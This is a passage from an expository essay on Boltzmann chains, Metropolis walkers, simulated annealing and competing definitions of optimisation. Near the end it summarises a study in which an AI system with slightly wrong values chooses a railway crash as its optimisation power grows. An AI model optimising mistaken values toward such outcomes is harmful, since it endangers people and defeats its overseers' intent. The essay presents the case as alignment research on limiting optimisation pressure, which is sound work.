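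In this trade-off, 1/β converts relative entropy into units of utility. As β rises, expected utility increases at a rate equal to the variance of utility, and relative entropy increases at β times that rate, so a small increase in relative entropy adds 1/β times as much utility. Converted to bits, the rate is 0.69 units of utility per bit at β = 1 and 0.23 at β = 3. *On Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets* (2026), which studies agents penalised for the information they use, also treats temperature as a conversion factor between utility and bits.

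Ortega and Braun use this trade-off as a theory of bounded rationality, the study of decision-makers with limited resources. The base distribution represents what a decision-maker would do without deliberating, and relative entropy represents the resources needed to change that behaviour. Their physical example is a gas molecule in a box. Pushing the molecule into a fraction p of the volume at constant temperature takes work proportional to −ln p, so less probable outcomes take more work to bring about. They also derive the logarithm from three assumptions: the resources needed for a change depend only on its probability, they add up over successive changes, and they are greater for less probable changes.

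On this reading, an infinite β describes a perfectly rational decision-maker, for whom information is free, and β = 0 describes one with no resources, which acts on its prior habits. Ortega and Braun call the maximum of J, (ln Z)/β, the certainty equivalent, meaning the sure payoff worth as much as the whole decision after the information cost is subtracted. In the row it is 1.91 at β = 1 (an expected utility of 2.37 minus an information cost of 0.46), 2.28 at β = 2 and 2.48 at β = 3. *The geometry of moral decision making* (2025) proves that, unless all utilities are equal, the certainty equivalent increases with β, from the average utility under q to the utility of the best state.

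Hack points out that the same distribution solves two related problems. The Boltzmann distribution at β = 1 has the highest expected utility of all distributions within 0.66 bits of uniform, and it is the most spread out of all distributions with an expected utility of 2.37. The first description sounds like a decision-maker doing its best with limited information, while physicists often use the second to derive the distribution for a gas. Being able to describe a system in the first way is therefore weak evidence that it limits its use of information. Hack also notes that bounded rationality includes departures from perfect rationality that don't come from limits on information.

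The system doesn't have to solve the trade-off either. Ortega and Braun point out that this would be harder than finding the best option, so a decision-maker with limited resources could not be expected to do it. They suggest instead that it samples options at random until its resources run out and keeps the best one, with β corresponding to the number of samples. In the row, the best of four random draws is E 59% of the time, the same as under the Boltzmann distribution at β = 1, but it is C only 0.16% of the time, compared with 2.9% under the Boltzmann distribution. Ortega and Braun prove that the difference between such distributions shrinks exponentially as β and the number of samples grow together. At large β, though, both distributions put nearly all their probability on the best option, so the theorem is of little use for moderate values of β.

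Using relative entropy as the cost is also open to dispute. *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (2025) objects that relative entropy is infinite whenever a decision-maker chooses something its prior ruled out, and that it ignores how similar the options are. Ortega (2026), in *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization*, treats it as one of a large family of costs, each giving a different pattern of choice. One alternative is the Pearson cost, the sum of q(x) × (p(x)/q(x) − 1)². In the row at β = 1, it makes probability a linear function of utility, with 0.36 on E and 0.06 on C. C's probability reaches exactly zero at β = 1.43, whereas under the Boltzmann distribution it is positive at every finite β. A general wish to save effort would therefore not be enough to produce the exponential weight, which follows from using relative entropy as the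 cost.

### When numbers outweigh quality

A state's Boltzmann weight depends on its own utility, but a group's total probability also depends on how many states it contains. Suppose one state has utility 1 and a million others have utility 0, with equal base probabilities. The good state has weight exp(β) and the others have a total weight of 1,000,000, so the good state holds half the probability only when

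β = ln 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8.

At β = 5 it holds about 0.015%, and at β = 10 only 2.2%. Its share climbs from 10% at β = 11.6 to 90% at β = 16.0. The variance of utility peaks within that range, at β = 13.8, so returns to β increase over a wide range of β before they diminish.

More generally, N states of equal utility u have a total weight of N exp(βu), which equals exp(β(u + (ln N)/β)). The group therefore has the same weight as a single state with utility u + (ln N)/β. The added (ln N)/β is the entropy term of free energy applied to a group, and it shrinks as β rises. Because N enters through its logarithm, a moderate β can outweigh even a huge number of poor states. A thousand times as many poor states would raise the threshold β from 13.8 to 20.7. Sampling at random and keeping the best would need about 693,000 draws for an even chance of finding the one good state in a million, and about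 693 million with a thousand times as many poor states. This difference in scaling is another reason not to read β as a count of samples.

The number of dimensions has a similar effect near a smooth peak. If utility falls by cx²/2 at a distance x from the peak along one direction, the Boltzmann distribution is a bell curve with variance 1/(βc), and the average loss of utility is 1/(2β), however sharp or flat the peak is. With K independent directions, the loss is K/(2β). Far more states lie slightly below the peak than exactly at it, so a system with 1,000 adjustable parameters settles an average of 5 units below the peak at β = 100.

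Whether this matters depends on how much worse the numerous states are. *When many noisy genes optimize information flow* (2025) models how much information a set of genes can carry about an input signal. It gives each setting of the parameters a Boltzmann weight, with information in place of utility. The parameters can then vary by more than one bit each, on average, while the information the genes carry stays within about 0.01 bits of its maximum.

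*Optimization principles, revisited* (2026) describes a similar case in vision. Many insects have light receptors in a regular lattice, while those in the human retina are disordered. In a model with 1,141 receptors, the regular arrangement captured the most information, but over a wide range of conditions a completely random one captured only a few per cent less. Disordered arrangements vastly outnumber regular ones, so if arrangements had Boltzmann weights, a system could settle on a disordered one even though the regular one was best. Someone who saw only the result might wrongly conclude that the receptors' positions did not affect the weights.

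### The units of utility

In the Boltzmann distribution, β and U appear only as the product βU. If we double every utility and halve β, every probability stays the same. In the example above, β is 13.8 and the good state has a utility of 1. If we measured utility in hundredths, the good state would have a utility of 100, and the same distribution would have β = 0.138. A value of β therefore has no meaning until we fix the units of utility. The product of β and the difference in utility between two states doesn't depend on those units, and it equals the logarithm of the ratio of the states' weights.

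In physics, energy has a standard scale, and a thermometer measures temperature without reference to how often a particular system visits each state. Theories of choice usually have neither a standard scale for utility nor an independent measure of temperature. Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A conversion between utility and information*, show that if desirability adds up over successive events and more desirable events are more probable, desirability must be the logarithm of probability times a positive constant, which only sets the units. Any distribution that gives every state a positive probability is a Boltzmann distribution at β = 1 if we define the utility of each state as ln(p(x)/q(x)).

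Comparing β between two systems is therefore meaningful only if their utilities are on a common scale. Within a single system with fixed utilities, we can say that β has doubled, because the ratio of the two values is the same in any units. But the settled distribution would be the same if β had stayed constant and every difference in utility had doubled. The relative entropies in the table do not depend on the units because they are calculated from the probabilities alone, although units do cause problems for some other measures in bits.

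## Does a colder system reach better states sooner?

Raising β speeds up a Metropolis walker where it has a slope to follow and slows it down where it has to cross a valley. Two small examples show how large both effects can be on the hitting time, which is the number of steps until the walker first reaches the best state.

### A slope to follow

In one example, each state is a string of 20 bits, and its utility is the number of ones. The system starts from all zeros, and at each step it proposes to flip one bit chosen at random. The best of the 1,048,576 states is the string of all ones. No other state is a local peak, because flipping any zero to a one raises utility.

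At very high β the walker rejects every flip from one to zero, so it never loses ground. When it has j ones, it proposes one of the remaining zeros with probability (20 − j)/20, which takes 20/(20 − j) steps on average. Adding up these waits from j = 0 to j = 19 gives

20 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/20) ≈ 72 steps.

At β = 0 the walker accepts every flip, and the expected hitting time is about 1.11 million steps. Nearly all of those steps come after the walker first reaches 19 of the 20 ones. With 19 ones, it has only a 1 in 20 chance of flipping the remaining zero on the next step. Otherwise it drops to 18 ones and then usually further, because most strings have about ten ones.

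| β | Expected steps to reach all ones |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,110,000 |
| 1 | 1,760 |
| 2 | 169 |
| 3 | 93 |
| Limit | 72 |

Raising β from 0 to 1 cuts the time by a factor of about 630, but raising it from 3 to infinity saves only 21 steps.

### A valley in the way

In the row of five states, a walker that starts on A (utility 2) has to pass through B (1), C (0) and D (1) to reach E (3), so the hitting time is the sum of the expected times for the four moves to the right.

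To find the expected time to get from a state x to its right-hand neighbour y, imagine that we put the walker back on x whenever it steps to y. It then stays on x and the states to the left of x forever. Write w(x) for the Boltzmann weight of x, and W(x) for the total weight of x and everything to its left. In the long run the walker spends a share w(x)/W(x) of its time on x, so it steps to y on a fraction w(x)P(x → y)/W(x) of all steps. After each of these steps it starts again from x, so the average wait is the reciprocal:

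expected steps from x to y = W(x) / (w(x) P(x → y)).

Under the Metropolis rule, w(x)P(x → y) is half the smaller of w(x) and w(y). The four waits at β = 1 are as follows.

| Move | W(x) | Smaller weight | Expected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 7.39 | 2.72 | 5.4 |
| B to C | 10.11 | 1 | 20.2 |
| C to D | 11.11 | 1 | 22.2 |
| D to E | 13.83 | 2.72 | 10.2 |

They add up to 58 steps. For any β of zero or more, the same sum is

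4 exp(2β) + 8 exp(β) + 6 + 2 exp(−β),

which gives 20 steps at β = 0, 58 at β = 1, 284 at β = 2 and 1,780 at β = 3. No other β, positive or negative, is as fast as zero. For the bit strings, cooling cut the hitting time by a factor of about 15,000. Here it lengthens the hitting time without limit.

### Barriers and metastability

At high β the term 4 exp(2β) dominates, and the 2 in its exponent is the difference in utility between A and C. This difference is the depth of the barrier around A, the least utility the walker must give up to reach a better state. While it is stuck near A, the walker visits C only about exp(−2β) times as often as A, so it rarely gets a chance to leave. In general, the time to escape across a barrier of depth d grows roughly as exp(βd), so each extra unit of β multiplies it by about exp(d), or 7.4 here.

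E lies 3 below the barrier around it, so leaving E takes longer. At β = 3, going from E to A takes about 34,000 steps, compared with 1,780 from A to E.

The number of escape routes matters as well as the depth. Dimitris Bertsimas and John Tsitsiklis of MIT explain that a walker's chance of escaping along any one path is at most exp(−βd) per attempt, but its total chance can still be substantial if there are many paths. They describe an example by the engineer Bruce Hajek in which N identical, independent three-state problems make up one large problem with 3ᴺ states. If β suits the size of the problem, the expected hitting time grows only as a power of N. When the walker is far from the best state, many of the small problems still need fixing, and progress on any of them raises utility.

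A walker that hasn't yet escaped can look as though it has settled. At β = 3, a walker that starts on A spends about 95% of its time on A and 5% on B, and these shares stay almost constant for hundreds of steps. Its average utility over that period is 1.95, while the long-run average is 2.94. Physicists call this condition metastable. The walker has no memory, so having waited 1,000 steps doesn't bring its escape any closer. The escape itself takes only a few steps.

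### The best β for a deadline

Suppose the walker starts from A and we check on it after a fixed number of steps instead of waiting for it to reach E. The table gives its expected utility at that moment.

| Steps taken | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.40 | 2.33 | 2.18 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.40 | 2.37 | 2.80 | 2.39 |
| 10,000 | 1.40 | 2.37 | 2.82 | 2.94 |

After 100 steps, the walker at β = 3 has only about a 5% chance of having reached E, and its expected utility is about the same as when it started. The walker at β = 1 has almost settled, but at a lower expected utility than colder walkers eventually reach. The best constant β for this deadline is about 1.3, which gives an expected utility of 2.38. With more time, colder walkers do better, because they have time to cross the valley and are less likely to leave E afterwards.

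An intermediate β is not the best choice for very short deadlines. After ten steps, the walker at β = 1 averages a utility of 1.76, because it has often gone down into the valley but not had time to climb the other side. A walker at infinite β never leaves A, so it keeps its utility of 2.

The walker can also reach the best state and leave it before time runs out. At β = 0 it visits E within 100 steps more than 99% of the time, but it is on E at the hundredth step only 20% of the time. The chain alone doesn't record the best state visited so far, but a computer program can store that state and report it at the end. In this row, β = 0 would suit such a program best.

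### Cooling during the run

Changing β during the run can do better than any constant value. If the walker spends the first 90 of its 100 steps at β = 1 and the last ten at β = 3, its expected utility is 2.61 instead of 2.38. It has time to cross the valley during the warm steps, then climbs to the nearest peak during the cold steps and mostly stays there.

In *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983) based their method on the way people grow crystals, by melting a substance and then cooling it slowly, especially near its freezing point. Fast cooling leaves defects, or produces a glass whose atoms are stuck in a disordered arrangement. Kirkpatrick and his colleagues compared accepting only improvements to cooling a substance instantly, so they expected a method that did this to get stuck in the same way.

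One experiment divided the circuits of a microprocessor between two chips. Signals travel slowly between chips, so a good division has few connections between them, but it also has to put roughly equal numbers of circuits on each. The cost function added a penalty for imbalance to the number of crossing signals. These two aims conflict, which creates many local optima. The researchers recorded how many pins the two chips needed at a series of falling temperatures. Slow cooling found divisions that needed fewer pins than the best result of instant cooling.

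Kirkpatrick and colleagues suggested that annealing settles the broad features of a solution at high temperatures and the details at lower ones. They also proposed cooling slowly when the variance of the cost, divided by the square of the temperature, is large. A large value indicates that the system is changing from one kind of order to another, so it needs more time at that temperature. The variance of the cost also determines how fast expected utility rises with β in the settled distribution.

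### How slow the cooling must be

In *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing* (1988), Hajek proved exactly how slow cooling must be to guarantee the best state. Let d* be the depth of the deepest barrier that separates any state from the best ones. In the row it is 2, the depth of the barrier around A. For a schedule of the form

β(t) = ln(1 + t) / d,

where t is the number of steps taken, the probability of being on a best state tends to 1 if d is at least d*, and otherwise it does not.

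The chance of crossing the deepest barrier in one attempt is about exp(−βd*), which under this schedule is roughly t to the power −d*/d. If d is at least d*, these chances add up to infinity, so the walker always escapes from A again. If d is smaller, their sum is finite and the escapes eventually stop, possibly with the walker on the wrong peak. With d = 1 in the row, for example, the chance falls as 1/t², so the sum is finite.

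The schedule is far too slow for practical use. With d = 2, β reaches 3 after about 400 steps but reaches 10 only after 485 million. If the deepest barrier had a depth of 10, even reaching β = 3 would take about 10 trillion steps.

The guarantee is also of little use for a finite run. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis point out that the known bounds contain constants that are often larger than the number of states, so the bounds can't be used to prove that annealing beats checking every state in turn. A random walk at β = 0 has a better theoretical guarantee, because its chance of never having visited a best state falls exponentially with time, whereas the bound for annealing falls only as a power of time.

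In practice, people cool much faster and give up the guarantee. A common schedule multiplies the temperature by a fixed factor at each stage. Course notes from MIT describe a program that lowers it linearly over a preset number of steps.

The results are mixed. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis review tests by David Johnson and colleagues. Given equal computing time, annealing divided networks at best about 5% better than the leading traditional methods. It coloured networks about as well as a specialised method but took much longer, and it consistently did worse than the best method for finding short round trips between cities. In a separate study of network division, the choice of temperature schedule changed solution quality by up to 10%. *Simulated annealing, optimization, searching for ground states* (2023) describes annealing as an accepted tool for at least approximately solving messy problems.

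### Cliques that the walker can't find

For some problems, researchers have proved that the Metropolis rule takes impractically long. The best-known case concerns cliques, which are groups of vertices in a network that are all linked to one another. If each pair of n vertices is linked with probability ½, the largest clique has about 2 log₂ n vertices for large n. A greedy method, which adds vertices until no more fit, usually stops at about log₂ n.

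In 1992 the computer scientist Mark Jerrum studied whether the Metropolis rule could do better. In his chain, each state is a clique and its utility is the number of vertices it contains. Each step proposes adding or removing one random vertex, and the chain stays where it is if the result would not be a clique. Jerrum proved that from some starting cliques, the time to find a clique even 1% larger than log₂ n grows faster than any power of n.

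He then planted a very large clique by choosing k = n^α vertices and linking them all to one another. Even this didn't help the walker when α was below ½. For α above ½, he noted that we can find the planted vertices by picking those with the most links. He left open whether the Metropolis rule would also succeed there, and wrote that failure would be "a severe indictment" of the process as a way to look for large cliques.

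Chen, Mossel and Zadik proved in *Almost-Linear Planted Cliques Elude the Metropolis Process* (2022) that the process fails to find a planted clique of size n^α in an n-vertex graph for every α below 1. At any constant inverse temperature β, there is a starting clique from which the process needs at least n^(c log n) steps, for some constant c > 0, to collect even a small multiple of log n planted vertices. That number eventually exceeds any fixed power of n. If β is at most of order log n, finding any clique noticeably larger than log₂ n takes similarly long.

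A rough count suggests why. Suppose the current clique has i planted vertices and j others. Another planted vertex is already linked to the i planted ones, so it can join with probability 2^(−j). An ordinary vertex must be linked to all of them, so it can join with probability 2^(−i−j). There are therefore about (k/n) × 2^i planted candidates for each ordinary one. Until the clique has about log₂(n/k) planted vertices, ordinary candidates outnumber planted ones and the walker mostly adds ordinary vertices. With a million vertices, 4,000 of them planted, the clique needs about eight planted vertices, but at the start only one candidate in 250 is planted.

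The same count shows that the theorem is about very large networks. If 250,000 of the million vertices were planted, α would be about 0.9, and the walker would need only two of them before the odds turned in its favour. Angelini, Fachin and de Feo had earlier predicted from simulations that the walker would fail only up to an α of about 0.91, and warned that the limited size of their networks might have affected this figure.

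Many such proofs apply only to specially chosen starting states. Chen and colleagues also proved that the walker fails from the empty clique, the natural place to start, when β grows either more slowly or faster than log n. When β grows faster, the walker almost never removes a vertex, so it behaves like the greedy method. They did not settle the case where β grows in proportion to log n. They also showed that simulated tempering, in which β moves up and down at random, fails from some starting cliques.

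The failure depends on which states the walker can occupy. In *Finding planted cliques using gradient descent*, Gheissari, Jagannath and Xu (2023) let it occupy any set of vertices and added a penalty for missing links. A cold chain of this kind finds planted cliques of order √n in a time that grows only as a power of n if it starts from the full set of vertices, but it still fails if it starts from the empty set. Researchers widely believe, but have not proved, that every fast method fails for planted cliques much smaller than √n (*Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, 2026). The theorems about the Metropolis rule don't depend on that belief.

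### Slow to settle, quick to find

A chain can take a very long time to settle and still find a best state quickly, so a proof that it settles slowly doesn't show that it is bad at finding good states. *Time Lower Bounds for the Metropolis Process and Simulated Annealing* (Chen, Mikulincer and colleagues, 2023) gives an example using independent sets, which are groups of vertices with no links between them. Two groups of n vertices have every possible link between them and none within them, so the largest independent sets are the two whole groups. A cold chain that starts with no vertices soon fills one group, which is a best state. To settle, it would have to spend equal time on both groups, but it can't switch without first dropping all n vertices.

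For this reason, they proved limits on the best state the walker ever visits when it starts from the empty set. For any ε between 0 and ½, they constructed networks with independent sets of about n^(1−2ε) vertices in which the walker almost certainly finds none larger than 2n^ε, even in exponentially many steps. This holds however β changes during the run, even if someone adjusts it in response to the walker's progress.

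They also found that the walker can be slow on easy problems. On trees, which are connected networks without loops, a simple greedy method finds a largest independent set. But on some trees, the Metropolis rule needs exponentially many steps to have a reasonable chance of finding one, under any preset schedule. If we accept a set that is, say, 1% smaller than the largest, the walker can find one at a constant β in a time that grows only as a power of n.

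Skachkov and Dorn (2026), in *Single-Vertex Metropolis on Minor-Free Graphs*, extended this positive result to a much wider class, which includes all planar graphs, the networks that we can draw on paper without any links crossing. To get within a fraction ε of the largest set, they use a constant β proportional to 1/ε. Their proof divides the network into regions of about 1/ε² vertices each. As long as the walker's set is too small, many regions offer an improvement, and the walker can make each one by temporarily giving up about 1/ε vertices. β times the depth of the barrier is then about 1/ε², and the walker succeeds with probability 1 − δ within

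exp(C/ε²) × n × (n + ln(1/δ)) steps,

where C is a constant for the class of networks. The cost of crossing a barrier is still exponential in its depth, but the depth depends only on the accuracy we want, so a larger network has more barriers and not deeper ones.

The result requires the vertices to have similar values. Skachkov and Dorn also consider a star, in which one hub is linked to many outer vertices that have no links to each other. If the hub is worth more than all the outer vertices combined, the best independent set is the hub alone. A walker that starts from the empty set will almost certainly add outer vertices first, and it then has to drop all of them before it can add the hub. If the values can differ by any amount, a single run of reasonable length can't guarantee any fixed fraction of the best value, even if someone adjusts β during the run.

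## Do the proposed definitions of optimisation count it in?

Given enough time, a colder walker ends up on better states. Whether that makes it an optimiser depends on the definition, and *Defining optimization*, by the research group Dovetail, acknowledges that there is no accepted formal one. People feel they can recognise optimisation but have struggled to say exactly what they are recognising. Whether the row of five states counts as an optimiser varies between the proposed definitions, and under some of them it also depends on β.

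### How unlikely is the outcome?

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed measuring optimisation by how small a target the system hits. We rank all the states from worst to best, see where the system ends up, and find the share of states that are at least that good. Then

optimisation power of x = −log₂(share of states at least as good as x),

so each extra bit means a target half the size. In the row, E is the only state as good as E, so its share is 1/5 and its score is 2.32 bits. A scores 1.32 bits, B and D score 0.32, and C scores zero. Averaging these scores over the long-run distribution of a Metropolis walker gives the following values.

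| β | Average optimisation power (bits) |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.28 |
| 0 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 1.71 |
| 3 | 2.27 |
| Limit | 2.32 |

Raising β never lowers the average score, whatever the state space, because it moves probability towards states with higher utility, and those states never have lower scores than states with less utility.

But a walker at β = 0 still scores 0.86 bits, even though utility doesn't affect which states it visits. The score is above zero even at β = −1, where worse states are more likely. Alex Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) also points out that the median state scores one bit, so in a sense one bit is the default. With very many states and no ties, random draws average 1.44 bits. We therefore need to subtract a baseline before treating a positive score as evidence of optimisation.

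Altair suggests using the difference in score between two states, which he calls relative optimisation. A walker at β = 1 that starts on C gains 1.71 bits on average by the time it settles, while one that starts on E loses 0.61 bits. The difference doesn't isolate the effect of utility either, since an indifferent walker that starts on C, the worst state, gains 0.86 bits just by wandering away from it.

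In *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, Altair also subtracts the average change over a set of starting states. If we use all five states, though, that average already includes the effect of the rule, so the five adjusted scores must average zero. The adjustment shows which starting states give unusually high scores under a rule, but not whether the rule optimises. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) describes a more suitable comparison, with a reference agent that lets the environment run its default course. If the reference is a walker at β = 0, the walker at β = 1 keeps about half of its 1.71 bits, wherever it starts.

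We still have to choose the default. Yudkowsky allows any prior measure that describes the unoptimised probabilities, and counting states equally is only one choice. If the walker is a molecule at a fixed temperature, and we take the ordinary behaviour of molecules at that temperature as the default, the baseline is the Boltzmann distribution itself and the average score at β = 1 drops to 0.52 bits. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) raises the related problem that Yudkowsky's measure is often explained in terms of "random tries" without saying what a random try is. If it is a draw from all five states, reaching E scores 2.32 bits. If it is one random step, reaching E from D scores only one bit, because half of such steps succeed, and reaching E from A is impossible.

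The score also depends on the number of states and how we divide them. If we split C into ten equally bad states, E's score rises from 2.32 to 3.81 bits, although E itself has not changed. Among 20-bit strings ranked by their number of ones, a string with ten ones (typical at β = 0) scores 0.8 bits, one with 15 (typical at β = 1) scores 5.6, and the string of all ones scores 20.

None of this measures how hard the target was to reach. A walker that reaches E from D gets the same score as one that crosses the valley from A. When a reader pointed out that finding the highest of many peaks seems more impressive than climbing a single hill, Yudkowsky replied that this was a question about effort, which he had left out of the measure on purpose.

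Yudkowsky also requires more than a high score to call something an optimiser. Calling it one must improve our predictions, and there must be no better description that doesn't use the idea of optimisation. We don't need to say that a coin wants to land heads, for example, if "it always lands heads" predicts just as much. The Metropolis rule is a short mechanical description that gives the probability of every step, so calling the walker an optimiser adds little for someone who knows the rule. It would add more for someone who knows only that the walker keeps turning up on E, whatever happens to it on the way. Yudkowsky accepts that this part of the test depends on what the observer knows.

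### Does the system recover?

Alex Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from anywhere in a broad set of configurations, the basin of attraction, into a much smaller target set, even if something disturbs it along the way. John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, borrows Flint's example of building a house. Many different piles of lumber lead to the same finished house, and the house still gets built if someone moves all the lumber ten feet to the left.

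Let the target be E and the basin be all five states. At β = 3, the walker spends 95% of its time on E in the long run, wherever it starts. Because it has no memory, we can move it to any state, as many times as we like, and its long-run share of time on E afterwards will be the same. By that standard, it is extremely robust to changes in its position.

Recovery can be slow, however. If we push the walker from E to D, it usually returns within a few steps, but about 5% of the time it moves to C first. From C it is equally likely to reach A or E first, and if it reaches A, it takes about 1,800 more steps on average to reach E. The average recovery time is therefore 44 steps from D and about 890 from C.

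We could instead let the target be both peaks, A and E. Flint's definition allows a target set to contain several states, as when a ball rolls into one of several hollows. From C, the walker reaches one of the peaks in about three steps on average. So the walker is an optimising system with two target states over ten steps, and with a single target state over 10,000 steps. We have to choose a time scale before we can clearly tell whether the walker meets the definition.

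At β = 0 the walker does not meet the definition, because it ends up equally likely to be on any state and so does not tend towards any smaller set. The long-run probability of E is 20% at β = 0, 20.3% at β = 0.01 and 59% at β = 1. No value of β marks the point where a tendency begins, which fits Flint's view that systems vary continuously in how strongly they optimise. In a large state space the change can be much more abrupt, as in the earlier example with one good state and a million poor ones.

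Unlike a ball at rest at the bottom of a bowl, a settled walker also keeps leaving its target. It stays on E for about 800 steps at a time at β = 3, but only about 15 at β = 1. If the definition required the system to stay in its target set, every Boltzmann chain with a finite β would fail. Flint requires only a tendency, and the walker surely has one at β = 3, where it is on E 95% of the time. The case for β = 1 is weaker, since the walker is somewhere else 41% of the time.

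Flint also asks how far a system divides into an optimising part and the part it acts on. Flint calls this property duality, and *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* discusses it under that name. A computer running the Metropolis rule has such a division. If we overwrite the stored position, the program will recover, but if we corrupt the program, it may never reach E again. A molecule moving between hollows in a warm surface has no separate part that optimises.

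The computer and the molecule also differ in retargetability, the ease with which a small change gives a system a different target while leaving it equally effective. In the computer, changing the sign of β makes C the favoured state, and changing A's stored utility from 2 to 4 makes A the favoured state. To retarget the molecule, we would have to reshape the surface. Both systems can have identical probabilities for every move, so duality and retargetability are properties of the physical system that carries out the Boltzmann chain, not of the chain itself.

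### What happens as power increases?

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, give the definition that fits Boltzmann weights most directly. They define an Optimizer as a map that takes three inputs: an amount of optimising power k, a target value function, and an initial distribution that gives every state some probability. Its output is another distribution over the states. It has to meet four conditions:

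1. At k = 0, the output is the initial distribution.
2. As k increases, the expected value of the target never falls.
3. As k grows without limit, the probability of beating any value below the best possible one tends to 1.
4. As k grows without limit, the expected value of the target tends to the best possible value.

Cross and colleagues prove that conditions 3 and 4 are equivalent when values are bounded, as they are in the row. When values are unbounded, a system can meet one condition and fail the other. Suppose a system puts probability 1/k on a state worth k² and the rest on a state worth nothing. As k grows, its expected value, k, grows without limit, but it becomes almost certain to end up with nothing, so it fails condition 3. Suppose instead that the best state is worth zero, and the system puts probability 1/k on a state worth −k and the rest on the best state. As k grows, it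 almost always reaches the best state, but its expected value stays at −1, so it fails condition 4.

Their main example is the "Boltzmann optimizer", which multiplies each state's initial probability by exp(k × value) and rescales the results to add up to one. This is the settled distribution of the global draw, with k in place of β. At k = 0, exp(k × value) is 1 for every state, so condition 1 holds. The other three conditions hold because, as we already know, raising β never lowers expected utility, and as β grows without bound, all the probability goes to the best states.

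The Metropolis rule also passes if the initial distribution is uniform and we wait for the walker to settle. The neighbour-weighted rule may not. If the end states don't count as their own neighbours, it leaves the walker on D half the time even at infinite β.

Stopping early can also disqualify the Metropolis walker. Suppose it starts on a random state and we stop it after 1,000 steps. At β = 2 its expected utility is about 2.8. At infinite β it climbs to the nearest peak and never leaves, so it finishes on A half the time and its expected utility is 2.5. More power therefore gives a worse outcome, which breaks condition 2, and the even chance of finishing on A breaks conditions 3 and 4. Whether the same rule meets the definition thus depends on how long we let it run.

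The conditions apply only to end distributions, not to how a system produces them. Cross and colleagues give a second example that goes straight to a best state for every k above zero and meets all four conditions. It could represent an exhaustive search, a lucky guess or a table of answers prepared in advance.

The conditions also don't apply to a system with one fixed β, because they describe how outcomes change across a family of distributions as power increases. The walker at β = 1 has only one distribution, which could belong to a family that meets the conditions or to one that doesn't, so the question of whether this walker is an Optimizer has no answer.

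This breadth suits Cross and colleagues, who want to know when an AI system with almost the right values would still cause a disaster, and who want results that hold for every kind of optimisation. In one example, a system controls two railway switches. People value the four settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last of which causes a crash. The system has learned the first three values correctly but values the crash at 1.0. Every Optimizer ends up choosing the crash as k grows without limit.

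At finite k, however, the two kinds of Optimizer behave differently. If all four settings start equally likely, people's expected value is 0.5. The Boltzmann optimizer lowers it to 0.49 at k = 1 and 0.26 at k = 10, while the map that jumps to the maximum lowers it to zero as soon as k is positive. Cross and colleagues conclude that limiting optimisation pressure could be safer than relying on training alone. The details that their definition leaves out matter a great deal for that purpose.

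### Bottle caps, metal bars and other hard cases

A definition that includes the walker may be too broad. Any system with an attractor, a set of states that it moves into and stays in, seems to qualify under Flint's definition, including a ball rolling into a hole. *Defining optimization* accepts this consequence. Dovetail considers such systems optimisers, but dull ones, and considers agents the interesting optimisers. On this view, calling the Boltzmann chain an optimiser is a modest claim, because many simple systems are optimisers too.

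A metal bar is harder to accept as an optimiser. If one end is hot and the other cold, the temperature evens out, and it does so again if we reheat one end. Uniform temperature looks like a small target with a broad basin. Two gases in a container similarly mix, and *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* treats this as optimisation when we rank states by entropy.

A walker on strings of 1,000 bits at β = 0 shows what has gone wrong. Starting from all zeros, it soon has between 450 and 550 ones, and it returns to that range whenever we disturb it. The range contains 99.9% of the strings, so the walker can end up there without preferring any string to another. The range looks like a small target only if we describe each string by its number of ones, because it then covers just 101 of the 1,001 possible values.

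The metal bar also fails Flint's test if we count detailed arrangements of its energy, because almost all of them look uniform, which makes its target nearly as large as its basin. The test therefore needs an agreed way of counting states, as Yudkowsky's measure does. The walker at β = 3 passes when we count the five states equally, because it concentrates on one of them.

Daniel Filan raised a different problem in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018). He considers definitions on which a system optimises a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. A cap on a bottle of water would then be optimising the amount of water inside, even though it is only a rigid object. Filan also gives the example of his liver. He would be dead and earn no money without it, but it would be odd to say that it is optimising his bank balance.

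A wall in the row can act as a bottle cap. If we put an indifferent walker on E and build a wall between D and E, the walker stays on E forever. On Yudkowsky's measure alone, it scores 2.32 bits, which is the maximum and more than a freely moving walker scores at any finite β. Flint's definition handles this case better, because if we move the walker to D, it never gets back to E. A Metropolis walker at β = 3 does get back, so it differs from a bottle cap in the way Flint thinks is important.

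The liver has a counterpart too, in the source of random proposals that a computer needs to run the Metropolis rule. Without random numbers, a walker that starts on A would never reach E, so they raise the walker's expected utility considerably. But they contain no information about which states are better. Comparing outcomes with and without a component therefore shows whether the system depends on it, but not whether the component optimises.

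In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan argues that the same comparison can also miss optimisers. The idea comes from thought experiments about moral responsibility, in which a person acts freely but a hidden backup would have produced the same act anyway. Suppose we add a device to the row that moves the walker to E if the rule stops favouring better states. Removing the rule would then not make the outcome worse, so the rule would not count as an optimiser under this comparison, even though it works exactly as it did without the device.

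Filan suggests that a definition should refer to a system's internal details. He counts gradient ascent as optimisation because he can see that each step improves the objective a little. A Metropolis walker doesn't clearly meet that standard, since it sometimes accepts a worse state and, once it has settled, lowers utility as often as it raises it. But it does compare utilities at every step, whereas a bottle cap doesn't compare water levels and a liver doesn't compare bank balances. In a later review of the post, Filan wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet developed such a definition.

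### Systems that spread out

Dovetail also lists ergodic systems as a difficult case. An ergodic system eventually spreads over its whole state space, so in some sense it can't optimise. The Boltzmann chain at finite β visits every state repeatedly, but it spends more time in some than in others, so the objection doesn't seem to apply to it.

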